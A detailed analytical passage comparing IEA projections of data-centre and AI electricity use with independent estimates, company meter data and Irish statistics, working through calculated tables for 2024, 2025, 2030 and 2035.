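In April 2025 the IEA projected that electricity demand from AI-optimised data centres would more than quadruple by 2030, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's news item *AI set to drive doubling of electricity demand from data centres*. A year later the agency expected it to triple, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The difference probably reflects different starting years rather than a cut to the projection.

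In the 2026 statement, electricity use at AI-focused data centres triples between 2025 and 2030. In the 2025 statement, it more than quadruples by 2030, presumably from 2024, since the accompanying projection that total data-centre use would more than double starts from the 2024 estimate. Use at AI-focused centres rose by half between 2024 and 2025, so tripling from 2025 would bring it to about 4.5 times the 2024 level (3 × 1.5), which matches "more than quadruple".

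Spencer and colleagues expect AI-focused centres to use around 465 TWh in 2030, more than three times as much as in 2025. This is the only published figure in terawatt-hours. These centres therefore used at most about 155 TWh in 2025 (465 ÷ 3) and, before that year's 50% rise, at most about 103 TWh in 2024 (155 ÷ 1.5).

| Electricity use (TWh) | 2024 | 2025 | 2030, Base Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-focused data centres | up to 103 (calculated) | up to 155 (calculated) | about 465 |
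| All other data centres (calculated) | at least 313 | at least 330 | about 480 |
| All data centres | 416 | 485 | 945 |
| AI-focused share (calculated) | up to 25% | up to 32% | 49% |

The true values for 2024 and 2025 are probably not far below these limits, because the executive summary of the 2026 report describes the growth simply as "tripling". With a multiple of 3.3 instead of 3, AI-focused centres would have used 94 TWh in 2024 and 141 TWh in 2025.

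If the upper limits are right, AI-focused centres added 52 TWh in 2025, three-quarters of the growth at all data centres, and use at other data centres rose by only about 5%. The Base Case would then also depend on growth at these other centres increasing to almost 8% a year to 2030. If the lower values are right, use at the other centres grew by about 7% in 2025 and would need to keep growing at about that rate.

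It is hard to say whether the 50% rise surprised the IEA. If electricity use at AI-focused centres grew at a constant rate from 103 TWh in 2024 to 465 TWh in 2030, it would rise by 28% a year and reach 132 TWh in 2025. The estimate for 2025 is up to 23 TWh higher, a much larger gap than the 8 TWh for all data centres. But the IEA may have expected use at AI-focused centres to grow fastest at the start of the period. It says only that growth in total data-centre use matched its projections.

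### Servers, buildings and tasks

News reports use "AI's electricity use" for at least three different quantities.

The narrowest measure is the electricity used by accelerated servers alone. The IEA attributed 15% of data-centre electricity use in 2024 to them, or about 62 TWh (416 × 0.15). That was 24% of the electricity used by all servers. In its 2025 report, the agency projected that their use would grow by 30% a year, reaching about 300 TWh in 2030, or 4.8 times the 2024 figure. Accelerated servers are easy to confuse with AI-focused data centres because their electricity use would also "more than quadruple".

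The figures for AI-focused data centres are higher than those for accelerated servers because they cover whole sites, including cooling, power equipment, storage, networks and any conventional servers in the same buildings. By the calculations above, these sites used up to 1.7 times as much electricity as accelerated servers in 2024, and would use about 1.5 times as much in 2030.

The share of the sector's growth that people attribute to AI depends on whether they count accelerated servers or AI-focused data centres. In the 2025 report, accelerated servers account for almost half of the increase in data-centre electricity use to 2030. AI-focused data centres account for about two-thirds of it, as calculated from the table.

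Most people think of AI's electricity use as the electricity used for AI tasks, wherever they run, but nobody has good data on that. Some AI models run on phones and laptops, outside data centres. Companies that rent out data-centre space often cannot see what their customers' machines are doing. Google's researchers once reported that AI used 10% to 15% of the company's total energy between 2019 and 2021, but Google has since stopped publishing this figure and described the distinction between AI and other computing as "not meaningful".

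### The dispute over the 15% share

The IEA called accelerated servers an "imperfect proxy" for AI. On the day the 2025 report came out, Alex de Vries, who researches the energy use of digital technology at VU Amsterdam, said he thought its estimate of AI's share was too low. He also called the report "a bit vague when it comes to AI specifically", according to *Data Centers Will Use Twice as Much Energy by 2030*, Scientific American's reprint of a *Nature* article. The article gives no alternative figure from him and no reply from the IEA. Spencer and colleagues do not address the objection in their chapters on electricity demand.

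He soon published his own estimate, under the name Alex de Vries-Gao, in *Artificial intelligence* (de Vries-Gao, 2025), a commentary in the journal *Joule*. Companies do not report the electricity use of their AI hardware, so he based the estimate on a manufacturing bottleneck. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through a packaging process at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC that joins processors to high-bandwidth memory. Analysts broadly agree on how many silicon wafers TSMC can package this way in a year, and the size of each chip package determines how many fit on a wafer.

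In 2024, for example, Nvidia used about 115,000 wafers for its Hopper chips. At 29 chips per wafer, that is 3.3 million chips, each with a rated power of about 700 watts. Adding the other Nvidia and AMD chips of 2023 and 2024 brought the total to 3.8 GW. These two companies used 57% of TSMC's packaging capacity, so de Vries-Gao scaled the figure up to 6.7 GW to include chips such as Google's. He then added 79% for the rest of each server, which gave 12 GW. He assumed the equipment ran at 65% of its rated power in buildings with a PUE of 1.2.

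The estimated average draw was 5.3 GW for Nvidia and AMD systems alone and 9.4 GW for all systems. At those rates, they would use 46 to 82 TWh in 2025, which de Vries-Gao calculated as 11% to 20% of the IEA's data-centre total for 2024.

The IEA's 15% is near the middle of this range, so the range only weakly supports the view that 15% was too low. The IEA's figure also covers only servers, while de Vries-Gao's figures include cooling. Without cooling, his upper estimate falls from 82 to 68 TWh, or about 16% of the 2024 total. That estimate is also for a full year of running everything made by the end of 2024, although much of that hardware was not yet in service for most of 2024. However, he left out accelerators made before 2023, many of which were still running.

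Later descriptions omit the lower half of the range. In *The carbon and water footprints of data centers* (December 2025), de Vries-Gao set the IEA's 15% beside his own upper figure of 20% for AI's share at the end of 2024. VU Amsterdam's announcement, *AI’s hidden carbon and water footprint* (2025), gave a range of 15% to 20% for 2024.

Most of the disagreement disappears when the same categories are compared. Adding cooling raises the IEA's 15% for accelerated servers to 17% at the PUE of hyperscale sites (1.14) or 21% at the world average (1.41). Whole AI-focused sites used up to 25%. A critic who expected 20% or more for "AI" could therefore find such a figure in the IEA's data under a different label.

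### Estimates of AI power at the end of 2025

De Vries-Gao calculated that AI systems could be drawing 23 GW by the end of 2025 if TSMC doubled its packaging capacity again that year, as planned, and customers put the chips to use. That would be 42% of the IEA's 2025 average of 55 GW for all data centres. He described it as approaching half of all data-centre electricity use, comparing his end-of-2025 figure with the average for 2024.

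If AI systems' power draw had risen steadily from 9.4 GW to 23 GW during 2025, it would have averaged about 16 GW, or 142 TWh over the year. That is close to the upper limit of 155 TWh for the IEA's AI-focused data centres. The agreement has some value because De Vries-Gao's method starts from chip packaging and does not rely on the server shipment data that the IEA buys. But the estimate depends on a production target and an assumed 65% utilisation.

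The research group Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by major manufacturers as of 2025 would need about 30 GW to run at full rated power. It multiplies the rated power of each type of chip by the number sold, then multiplies the result by 2.5 to cover the rest of the server, networking, cooling and other infrastructure. Because the estimate assumes everything runs at full power, it is more comparable to the IEA's figure for installed capacity than to its figure for electricity use.

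News coverage has blurred that distinction. Business Today (2026), reporting on Stanford University's AI Index report, wrote that AI data centres "were using about 29.6 gigawatts" by late 2025, with 11.8 GW going to the chips themselves. The ratio of the two figures is 2.5, the same as Epoch AI's multiplier, so the Stanford figure is probably Epoch AI's estimate, or one made the same way, rather than independent evidence.

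| Source | What the figure covers | Power (GW) | Electricity if sustained for a year (TWh, calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spencer and colleagues | AI-focused data centres, average for 2025 | up to 18 (calculated) | up to 155 |
| de Vries-Gao | AI systems made in 2023 and 2024, average draw | 5.3–9.4 | 46–82 |
| de Vries-Gao | AI systems at the end of 2025 if output doubled, average draw | 23 | 201 |
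| Epoch AI | All AI chips sold as of 2025, full rated power | 30 | 263 |

The 30 GW of equipment that Epoch AI counted would use about 130 TWh in a year if it ran at half its rated power, which is roughly the capacity factor in the IEA's annex. It would use about 170 TWh at de Vries-Gao's 65%. Actual use in 2025 would be lower than either figure because many of the chips were sold during the year. The IEA's estimate of up to 155 TWh is therefore compatible with Epoch AI's count but may be a little high.

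Another estimate puts AI at about 20% of the 448 TWh that data centres used in 2025, according to eWeek's *AI Data Centers’ Environmental Footprint Goes Beyond Energy Use*, which cites an Associated Press summary. That is about 90 TWh, well below the IEA's upper limit for AI-focused sites, though part of the gap may again come from different definitions of AI.

Forecasts differ on how soon AI will account for more than half of data-centre electricity use. The consultancy Gartner expects AI servers to use more electricity than all conventional data-centre hardware by 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than all conventional data center hardware* (2026). In the IEA's Base Case, AI-focused data centres still use slightly less electricity than all other data centres in 2030.

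### From 50% growth to 25%

Electricity use at AI-focused data centres has to grow by an average of about 25% a year, half the 2025 rate, to reach 465 TWh in 2030. If growth of 50% a year continued, these sites would use almost 1,200 TWh in 2030, more than the Base Case projects for all data centres.

AI-focused centres added up to 52 TWh in 2025. To match the projection, they would have to add an average of 62 TWh a year from 2026 to 2030, even though their percentage growth would be slower. A steady 25% a year is unlikely, because it would mean adding only 38 TWh in 2026, a sharp drop, and more than 90 TWh in 2030. With equal additions each year, growth would slow from 40% in 2026 to 15% in 2030.

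The slowdown comes from forecasts of hardware sales. In the Base Case, annual shipments of AI accelerators rise by a factor of 2.2 between 2025 and 2030, or 17% a year, in line with Omdia's projections.

Electricity use can triple while annual shipments only slightly more than double, because electricity use depends on all the servers in operation, not just the year's new ones. A simplified example assumes that accelerators last five years and that shipments grew by 50% a year up to 2025 and grow by 17% a year afterwards. If shipments in 2025 are 1 unit, the accelerators in use at the end of that year are those shipped since 2021, or 2.6 units. By the end of 2030, those have all been replaced by the 8.2 units shipped over the following five years, so the number in use is 3.2 times what it was in 2025.

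The IEA also expects manufacturers to ship around 20 GW of accelerated servers a year by 2030, not counting cooling. This is below the 25 GW a year that analysts think memory production can support through 2027. In the example, shipments of 20 GW in 2030 would mean about 75 GW of accelerated servers in use. Running at half their capacity on average, they would use about 330 TWh a year. The 2025 report's growth rate of 30% a year gives about 300 TWh for the same servers. Cooling, networks and other equipment at AI-focused sites could plausibly account for the rest of the 465 TWh.

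The projected shipments, added capacity and electricity use are therefore consistent with one another. The calculation is rough, mainly because newer accelerators draw more power than older ones, so 2030 shipments measured in gigawatts would be more than 2.2 times those of 2025. It also doesn't test whether Omdia's forecast is right. If shipments grew by 30% a year instead of 17% in the same example, the number of accelerators in use would rise 4.5-fold, and AI-focused sites would use roughly 700 TWh of electricity in 2030.

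### Less electricity per task, but heavier tasks

Developers are cutting the electricity needed for a given AI task by at least a factor of ten a year, according to Spencer and colleagues. Google reported a 33-fold reduction in electricity use per Gemini text prompt over the 12 months to May 2025.

Better chips explain only a small part of this. The performance per watt of leading AI processors has improved by 30% to 40% a year. Better algorithms have contributed more, halving the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. Together they give a factor of roughly 4 a year. The rest has come mostly from changes in how developers run the models, such as processing many requests at once, storing results for reuse and calculating with less precise numbers.

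A simple text query uses less electricity than a microwave oven does in 10 seconds, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Google puts the median Gemini prompt at 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), and OpenAI puts the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 Wh. A bottom-up estimate by Microsoft's researchers for large models also gives a median of 0.34 Wh. These figures are between a sixth and an eighth of the IEA's April 2025 estimate of around 2 Wh for text generation. The IEA based that estimate on its own tests of openly available models and warned that commercial systems might be more efficient.

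Despite these savings, electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. If each task took a tenth of the electricity it had a year earlier, the higher total would have been enough for 15 times as many tasks of the same kind. Major AI companies reported three times as many active users and five times as much revenue. If all the electricity went to serving users, each user would have had to use about five times as much computing as before, measured in tasks of unchanged difficulty.

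Some of that is more frequent use, which lower costs encourage. But the tasks also require more computing than before. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Agents, which carry out multi-step jobs such as researching a question or writing software, call a model repeatedly and can keep working while nobody is waiting for a reply. Generating a video can take hundreds or thousands of times as much electricity as generating a short text.

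Spencer and colleagues estimate that an agent task with reasoning uses about 50 Wh, around 150 times OpenAI's figure for an average query. This is an order-of-magnitude estimate for a moderate task of four to six model calls, based on measurements of one openly available model with 70 billion parameters. It covers only the graphics chips and reflects standardised test conditions, not a commercial service tuned for efficiency. The estimate will soon be out of date if agents become more efficient as quickly as text queries did.

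### Planned capacity that text queries cannot explain

How much electricity would text queries use if everyone relied on them? Spencer and colleagues assume 10 billion queries a day, about as many as all internet searches worldwide and four times the number of prompts that ChatGPT received in mid-2025. To allow for some heavier requests, they use an average of 1 Wh, about three times the companies' figures:

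10 billion × 1 Wh × 365 days ≈ 3.6 TWh a year

That is less than 1% of what data centres used in 2025, or a constant draw of 0.4 GW. Individual AI companies are trying to secure tens of gigawatts of new computing capacity. At 1 Wh per query, people would have to make about 425 billion queries a day, or around 50 per person on Earth, to use 155 TWh a year.

The result is very different for heavier tasks. At 50 Wh each, 10 billion agent tasks a day would use about 180 TWh a year before cooling, more than the upper limit for all AI-focused data centres in 2025. Video could have a similar effect. In its 2025 report, the IEA calculated that 100 TWh would produce about 950 million hours of AI-generated video at the efficiency of the models it had tested. Netflix subscribers watched about 94 billion hours in the second half of 2024, about a hundred times as much.

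Several uses could absorb the planned capacity, but nobody outside the companies knows how much each will need. Spencer and colleagues list training, image and video generation, agents and business services that do not appear in public usage figures. None of the companies that published their electricity use per query has said how it will divide its future capacity among these uses. Training seems unlikely to account for most of today's electricity use, because the same report finds that the balance has shifted "decisively" from training models to running them.

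Some of the capacity may also be held in reserve for busy hours or later growth. A company that expects demand to grow several-fold will seek power connections long before it has work for the machines.

The IEA's model counts servers rather than tasks, so its projection does not require knowing the mix of tasks or guessing how many questions people will ask or how many agents they will run. The projected growth to 465 TWh therefore depends on the chip industry's expectation that customers will keep finding uses for accelerators, which published data on AI use cannot yet confirm.

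## What company reports, meters and other estimates show for 2025

Some of the largest technology companies publish their total electricity use, which they know from meters and bills. Those totals do not depend on the IEA's assumptions about servers. When Spencer and colleagues wrote in April 2026, the latest company figures were for 2024. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft used a combined 110 TWh that year, 20% more than in 2023. Google and Microsoft have since published figures for another year.

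### Google and Microsoft

Google's data centres used 30.8 TWh in 2024, almost all of the company's 32.1 TWh, according to TechRadar's *Google's data centers using more power than ever before*. New Project Media's *Google’s global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* (2026) reports that they used 11.8 TWh more in 2025. Adding that to the 2024 figure gives 42.6 TWh. S&P Global (2026) puts the increase at 38.4%. Google's *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* gives a 37% rise in company-wide electricity use and describes it as the largest load growth in the company's history. Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) covers January to December 2025, the same twelve months as the IEA's estimate.

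Microsoft used 37.0 TWh in the year to June 2025, up 24% from 29.8 TWh, according to its *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026). This total includes offices as well as data centres. The accounting firm Deloitte reviewed the latest year's figure but not earlier ones.

Half of Microsoft's reporting year falls in 2024, so its figure is probably too low for calendar 2025. If its electricity use kept growing at 24% a year, the company would have used about 41 or 42 TWh in the calendar year. But its growth rate had been falling, from 30% in the year to June 2023 to 27% and 24% in the next two years. The amount added each year still rose, from 5.4 to 6.3 to 7.2 TWh.

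The two companies' combined use rose 31%, from 60.6 to 79.6 TWh. The increase of 19 TWh is more than a quarter of the 69 TWh that the IEA estimates all the world's data centres added in 2025.

### Estimating Amazon's use from its water

Amazon knows its electricity use but publishes only the share that it matches with renewable energy, which was 100% in 2025. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report*, which checks that percentage, describes metered electricity and utility invoices as Amazon's main data sources. The total would include warehouses, offices and shops as well as data centres.

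Spencer and colleagues therefore derived the electricity use of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, from its water use. They do not publish the result separately, but subtracting Google's, Microsoft's and Meta's use from the 110 TWh leaves about 31 TWh for AWS. Meta used 18.4 TWh in 2024, according to Gadget Review's *Amazon’s Data Centers Used 2.5 Billion Gallons of Water Last Year*.

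The method relies on water usage effectiveness, the litres of water a data centre uses for each kilowatt-hour of computing. Amazon reports 0.12 litres per kilowatt-hour for 2025, total withdrawals of 9.4 billion litres and a PUE of 1.14. The calculation looks simple:

- 9.4 billion litres ÷ 0.12 litres per kilowatt-hour = 78 TWh for computing
- 78 TWh × 1.14 = 89 TWh including cooling and other overhead

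This result of 78 TWh is almost certainly too high, because Amazon's use could not plausibly have grown that much in a year from the 31 TWh implied for 2024. It would also require an average draw of 8.9 GW. S&P Global's *Amazon delivers on green commitments, but emissions rise amid the AI boom* (2026) puts the computing capacity of the data centres Amazon built itself at only a little over 7.2 GW in early 2026. Even if those sites ran at full power all year, rented sites would have to account for the difference.

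The most likely explanation is that the two water figures cover different sites. The 9.4 billion litres include leased and shared data centres, where cooling may need far more water, while the 0.12 litres may describe mainly sites Amazon runs itself. Suppose, for illustration, that Amazon's own sites used 30 TWh for computing at 0.12 litres per kilowatt-hour, and rented sites used 7 TWh at 0.84 litres, which Amazon gives as the industry average. Together they would withdraw about 9.5 billion litres, close to the reported total. They would use about 42 TWh of electricity, including overhead, which is less than half the result of the simple calculation.

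7.2 GW of equipment would also use about 30 TWh in a year at the IEA's average capacity factor of 48%, which matches the figure in the example. This is only a rough check because the capacity factor comes from the IEA's model.

Water figures are also difficult to compare between companies. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a white paper funded by AWS, explains that some operators count all the water they withdraw, while others count only the water that evaporates or is otherwise lost. Seven of the twenty largest operators do not publish a water-use ratio.

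The growth in Amazon's electricity use is easier to estimate than the total. Amazon withdrew 2% less water in 2025 at the sites it owns and operates, while the water it used per kilowatt-hour fell by 20%. If both changes apply to the same sites, electricity use for computing rose by about 22% (0.98 ÷ 0.80 = 1.225). Amazon rounds its figures for water use per kilowatt-hour to two decimal places, so the increase could be anywhere from 14% to 32%. AWS's revenue grew by 20% in the same year, which is consistent with the middle of that range.

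News reports more often quote another Amazon figure, a 34% rise in emissions from purchased electricity. That rise is a poor guide to electricity use because these emissions also depend on how the power was generated and on the company's renewable energy contracts. Under the same kind of accounting, Microsoft's emissions from purchased electricity rose about tenfold in a year when its electricity use rose 24%.

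### Combined growth at the four companies

Meta (2025) covers electricity use in 2024, so a four-company total for 2025 requires an estimate for Meta. The estimate in the table assumes that Meta's electricity use grew by 20% in 2025, the same rate at which the four companies' combined use grew in 2024.

| Company | Latest reporting year | Previous year (TWh) | Latest year (TWh) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
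| Google, data centres | January–December 2025 | 30.8 | 42.6 | 38% |
| Microsoft, whole company | July 2024–June 2025 | 29.8 | 37.0 | 24% |
| Amazon, AWS data centres | January–December 2025 | about 31 (calculated) | about 38 (calculated) | about 22% (calculated) |
| Meta | January–December 2024 | 18.4 in 2024 | about 22 in 2025 (assumed) | 20% (assumed) |
| All four | mixed | 110 | about 140 (calculated) | about 27% (calculated) |

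The assumption about Meta has a modest effect on the estimated growth in the four companies' combined electricity use. Their combined use would have risen by 23% if Meta's use had not grown, and by 30% if Meta's had grown by 40%. Allowing for the uncertainty about Amazon as well widens the range to 21–33%.

The IEA estimates that electricity use at hyperscale data centres rose by 20% in 2025. Even the low end of the range for the four companies is slightly above that. The companies' use also grew faster in 2024, by 20%, compared with 12% for the IEA's hyperscale total, as calculated from its tables. A difference in both years suggests that the two totals cover different things, rather than that the IEA misjudged 2025 in particular.

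### Why the company and hyperscale totals differ

The IEA put electricity use by hyperscale data centres at 166 TWh in 2024, 56 TWh more than the four companies reported or appeared to use. Its figure for 2025 is 200 TWh, about 60 TWh more than the four companies' total. The most obvious reason for the gap is that other companies also run very large data centres, including Chinese ones such as Alibaba and Tencent.

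Rented data centres have the opposite effect. S&P Global (2026) found from Microsoft's figures that the company's own data centres used 16 TWh in the year to June 2025, only about 43% of its electricity use. Most of the other 21 TWh probably went to servers in leased buildings, since offices could hardly have used that much. The IEA defines a building whose owner rents out space as a colocation data centre, even if Microsoft fills all of it.

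Leasing could also explain why the companies' electricity use grows faster than the hyperscale category's. When Microsoft rents a new building, its own total rises, but the IEA may count the extra electricity under colocation. Colocation use grew by 29% in 2024, when the companies' growth exceeded hyperscale growth by 8 percentage points.

It is unclear how strictly the IEA's model follows these definitions. The model starts from server sales, and a market-research firm may classify a server by who bought it rather than by who owns the building. This choice has a large effect on the comparison. If all of Microsoft's 21 TWh were counted as colocation, the four companies would account for at most about 119 TWh of the IEA's 200 TWh, leaving at least 81 TWh for other operators.

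If AWS used 89 TWh in 2025, the four companies together used about 190 TWh, which would leave only about 10 TWh of the IEA's hyperscale figure for all other hyperscale operators combined. In that case, either much of Amazon's use belongs in the colocation category or the IEA's hyperscale figure is too low. If Amazon published its total in terawatt-hours, that would resolve more of the uncertainty about the sector's size than the other three companies' reports combined.

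### What national meters can test

Ireland is one of the few countries where official statistics show data centres' electricity use separately. Its Central Statistics Office adds up their meter readings, which came to about 7 TWh in 2024. That was 10% more than in 2023 and 22% of all the electricity metered in the country.

For Ireland, these meter readings are better evidence than any model, but Irish data centres used only about a tenth of the IEA's 2024 figure for Europe and 1.7% of its figure for the world. If the IEA had misjudged Irish use by a fifth, its world total would be wrong by only about 1.4 TWh. The readings are more useful for checking the IEA's method than its total, because an analyst could apply its assumptions about utilisation and cooling to the servers in Ireland and compare the result with the meters.

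Irish growth is also a poor guide to growth elsewhere. The IEA estimates that European data-centre use rose by only 3% in 2024, when Irish use rose by 10%. The two figures are compatible because Ireland's extra 0.6 TWh is less than half of the IEA's estimated increase for all of Europe.

The United States would be a much better test, because it accounts for nearly half of the world's data-centre electricity use. But US electricity sales statistics group most data centres with shops, offices, schools and hospitals in the commercial class, which uses roughly 1,400 TWh a year. The IEA estimates that US data centres' electricity use grew by 41 TWh in 2025, which would raise commercial sales by about 3% if nothing else changed.

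Sales also change for other reasons. A hot summer can raise air-conditioning use by a similar amount, and more efficient lighting lowers sales every year. Some data centres are also in the industrial class, and electricity that a data centre generates on its own site does not count as a sale. National sales figures could therefore reveal an error of a factor of two or three in the IEA's estimate of US growth, but not an error of a fifth.

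Electricity sales figures are more informative for individual states. In states such as Virginia, where data centres make up a large share of commercial demand, a jump in sales is hard to explain without new data centres. It would confirm that they are drawing power, but not exactly how much.

### Other estimates of the world total

In November 2025 Gartner forecast that the world's data centres would use 448 TWh that year, 16% more than in 2024, and 980 TWh in 2030. News coverage, including the Associated Press summary that eWeek cited, has since given 448 TWh as an estimate for 2025. If that figure comes from Gartner, as the identical number suggests, it is a forecast made before the year ended and not a second estimate.

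| Source | 2024 (TWh) | 2025 (TWh) | Growth in 2025 | 2030 (TWh) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spencer and colleagues | 416 | 485 | 17% | 945 | Server model, without cryptocurrency mining |
| Gartner | 386 (calculated) | 448 | 16% | 980 | Market forecast made in November 2025 |
| Difference (calculated) | 30 | 37 | 1 point | −35 | |

Gartner's total for 2025 is 37 TWh, or 8%, below the IEA's, a gap equal to more than half of the year's growth. But their estimates of how fast use grew are almost the same. The International Data Center Authority also estimated growth of 17%.

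The three estimates of 16% or 17% growth may not be independent, so their agreement may not be strong confirmation. Only a few firms collect data on server sales, and most analysts buy this data or compare their own figures with it. The IEA, for example, uses older Gartner reports to check its shipment data. If the industry's count of AI servers were wrong, several estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

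Gartner's estimate for 2025 is lower than the IEA's, but its figure for 2030 is higher because it expects growth of 17% a year from 2025, compared with the IEA's 14%. Agreement on one year's total is therefore weak evidence of agreement on later growth, and vice versa.

### How the IEA's earlier estimates changed

The IEA's estimates for 2022 also show how uncertain the level of use is. In July 2023 its web page *Data Centres and Data Transmission Networks* put world use that year at 240 to 340 TWh, without cryptocurrency mining. Six months later, the agency's report *Electricity 2024* gave 460 TWh for 2022. Much of the increase came from including about 110 TWh for cryptocurrencies. Without them, the new figure was about 350 TWh, slightly above the top of the earlier range.

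The annexes of the 2025 and 2026 reports don't list a value for 2022. Assuming a constant growth rate between their figures for 2020 and 2023 gives about 327 TWh for 2022.

| When the IEA published it | Use in 2022, without cryptocurrency (TWh) | Difference from 327 TWh (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 240–340 | −87 to +13 |
| January 2024 | about 350 (calculated) | +23 |
| April 2025 and April 2026 | about 327 (calculated) | |

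The January 2024 estimate was therefore about 23 TWh, or 7%, higher than the agency's later figures imply, and the middle of the July 2023 range was 37 TWh lower. Both differences are several times the 8 TWh that separates the 2025 estimate from the constant-growth path. Both also concern a year that had already ended, so analysts could in principle have known how many servers the industry had shipped.

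Part of the change came from a new method. Before its 2025 report, the IEA based its figures on published studies instead of its own server model. Its estimates for past years have hardly changed since that report, but it has also kept the same method and largely the same inputs.

The IEA's first numerical projection beyond 2025 also looks high now. *Electricity 2024* gave a central case of just over 800 TWh for 2026, with a range of 620 to 1,050 TWh. Cryptocurrencies accounted for about 160 TWh of the central case, leaving about 640 TWh for data centres. If data-centre use grows at a constant rate from 485 TWh in 2025 to the current projection for 2030, it will be about 554 TWh in 2026. The earlier projection was about 86 TWh higher, a difference of more than a year's growth at the 2025 rate.

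Many news reports quoted the 460 TWh and the upper figure of about 1,000 TWh as the electricity use of "data centres", without mentioning that both included cryptocurrency. Data-centre use grew by almost half from 2022 to 2025 when both years are counted the same way, but a reader who compares that 460 TWh for 2022 with 485 TWh for 2025 would conclude that it had barely grown.

In its *World Energy Outlook* of October 2024, the IEA warned that sparse data made any projection for data centres "bound to be tentative", as Latitude Media reported. It estimated that growth to 2030 could vary by as much as 170 TWh. Six months later, the highest and lowest of its four cases for 2030 were about 590 TWh apart. By then the IEA had built a more detailed model and had become less willing to rule out extreme outcomes.

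### How well the evidence supports the growth rate and the level

Google and Microsoft together reported using 79.6 TWh, which is 16% of the IEA's total for 2025. For world use to have grown by 17%, all other data centres would have had to increase theirs by 14%, from 355 to 405 TWh. That is plausible, given Amazon's estimated growth and the number of new data centres that opened that year. But the company figures are also consistent with other outcomes. If use at the other data centres had grown by 10%, world use would have grown by 13%, and if it had grown by 20%, world use would have grown by 22%.

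Some of the growth in electricity use at large cloud companies also replaces use elsewhere. When a business closes its own server room and rents computing from Microsoft, Microsoft's electricity use rises and the business's falls. Cloud companies' reports record only the rise, so they overstate growth for the sector as a whole. The size of the overstatement depends on how quickly businesses are moving and how much less electricity the cloud company needs for the same work.

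Satellite images provide evidence, independent of server sales data, of rapid construction. Spencer and colleagues used such images to track the largest data centres designed for AI, and found that their capacity more than tripled in 18 months, a rate of more than doubling every year. But this capacity can grow much faster than the sector's electricity use, because these sites started from a small base and a finished building may take months to fill with working servers.

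Data-centre electricity use very likely grew faster in 2025 than the 12% a year that the IEA gives for the period since 2017. Google's and Microsoft's meters show exceptional growth, Amazon's water figures also suggest rapid growth, and outside estimates of global growth are within a percentage point of the IEA's. The evidence for a rate of exactly 17% is weaker, because the estimates that agree on it probably share data.

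Total electricity use in 2025 is less certain than its growth rate. Gartner's total is 8% lower than the IEA's, and the IEA's figures for 2022 have changed by about as much. An 8% error in the IEA's 2025 estimate would be 39 TWh, about five times the 8 TWh gap between that estimate and the constant-growth path. None of the available company or national data could show a gap that small.

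## How the 2030 and 2035 projections changed

The IEA's central projection for data-centre electricity use hardly changed between April 2025 and April 2026, but the three alternative cases changed a lot. The highest case for 2030 fell by a fifth and the lowest rose by a quarter. The table compares the cases in the annex to the IEA's first report with those in the annex by Spencer and colleagues, in TWh.

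| Case | 2030, April 2025 | 2030, April 2026 | Change (calculated) | 2035, April 2025 | 2035, April 2026 | Change (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | 1,264 | 1,008 | −256 | 1,719 | 1,637 | −82 |
| Base | 946 | 945 | −1 | 1,193 | 1,193 | 0 |
| High Efficiency | 792 | 868 | +76 | 972 | 1,013 | +41 |
| Headwinds | 669 | 833 | +164 | 707 | 942 | +235 |
| Highest minus lowest (calculated) | 595 | 175 | −420 | 1,012 | 695 | −317 |

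The Base Case projection for 2030 did not rise. The headline figure went from about 945 to about 950 TWh only because the 2026 text rounds the 945 TWh in its table. That table figure is 1 TWh lower than the one in the 2025 table, probably also because of rounding. The web chapter of the IEA's 2025 report also rounds the 2035 figures, to more than 1,700 TWh for Lift-Off, around 970 TWh for High Efficiency and around 700 TWh for Headwinds.

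The Base Case figures for 2035 also agree to within 1 TWh for each type of data centre, so the IEA seems to have reviewed its central projection and kept it, much as it seems to have kept its 2025 figure. Spencer and colleagues write that the existing case still strikes a fair balance between booming investment, which might seem to call for an upward revision, and the obstacles to building.

### A narrower range for 2030

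In the April 2025 version of the Lift-Off Case, data centres use three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2024. In the updated version, they use 2.4 times as much, only 7% more than in the Base Case. Spencer and colleagues attribute the change to equipment shortages and local opposition to new sites, which make very fast growth before 2030 less likely.

The range for 2030 would have narrowed somewhat anyway, because one of the six years between 2024 and 2030 had passed. Electricity use grew by an average of 20% a year in the original Lift-Off Case and 8% in the original Headwinds Case. At those rates, use would rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to about 1,224 TWh or 721 TWh in 2030, a range of roughly 500 TWh. The passing of a year therefore accounts for about 90 TWh of the 420 TWh reduction in the range, and the agency's changes to the cases account for the rest.

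In October 2024, the IEA thought growth in data-centre electricity use to 2030 could vary by 170 TWh. It then widened that range and narrowed it again within 18 months, and the new range is only slightly wider than the first.

The range for 2035 narrowed much less, because growth in the Lift-Off Case is now fastest after 2030. Electricity use in that case rises by about 10% a year between 2030 and 2035, or an average of 126 TWh a year. In the original, it rose by 6% a year, or an average of 91 TWh. The change in assumptions is consistent with later growth. In 2025 the IEA assumed a more resilient supply chain, which let companies build faster. In 2026 Spencer and colleagues assume that the industry and governments clear the bottlenecks "over time".

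The summary of the 2026 report mentions the prospect of "an even higher upside case after 2030", but the tables do not include that case. The Lift-Off figure for 2035 is 82 TWh lower than in the 2025 report, and only the part for hyperscale data centres rose, from 626 to 652 TWh. Faster growth after 2030 does not fully make up for the delay before it.

### Testing "largely unchanged"

Spencer and colleagues write that the Headwinds and High Efficiency Cases "remain largely unchanged", although they start to diverge from the Base Case somewhat later. They attribute this delay to strong near-term investment in data centres and the adoption of AI that uses more energy, such as agents.

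This description is reasonable for the High Efficiency Case, whose projection rose by 10% for 2030 but by only 4% for 2035. One would expect that pattern if the same savings arrived a few years late.

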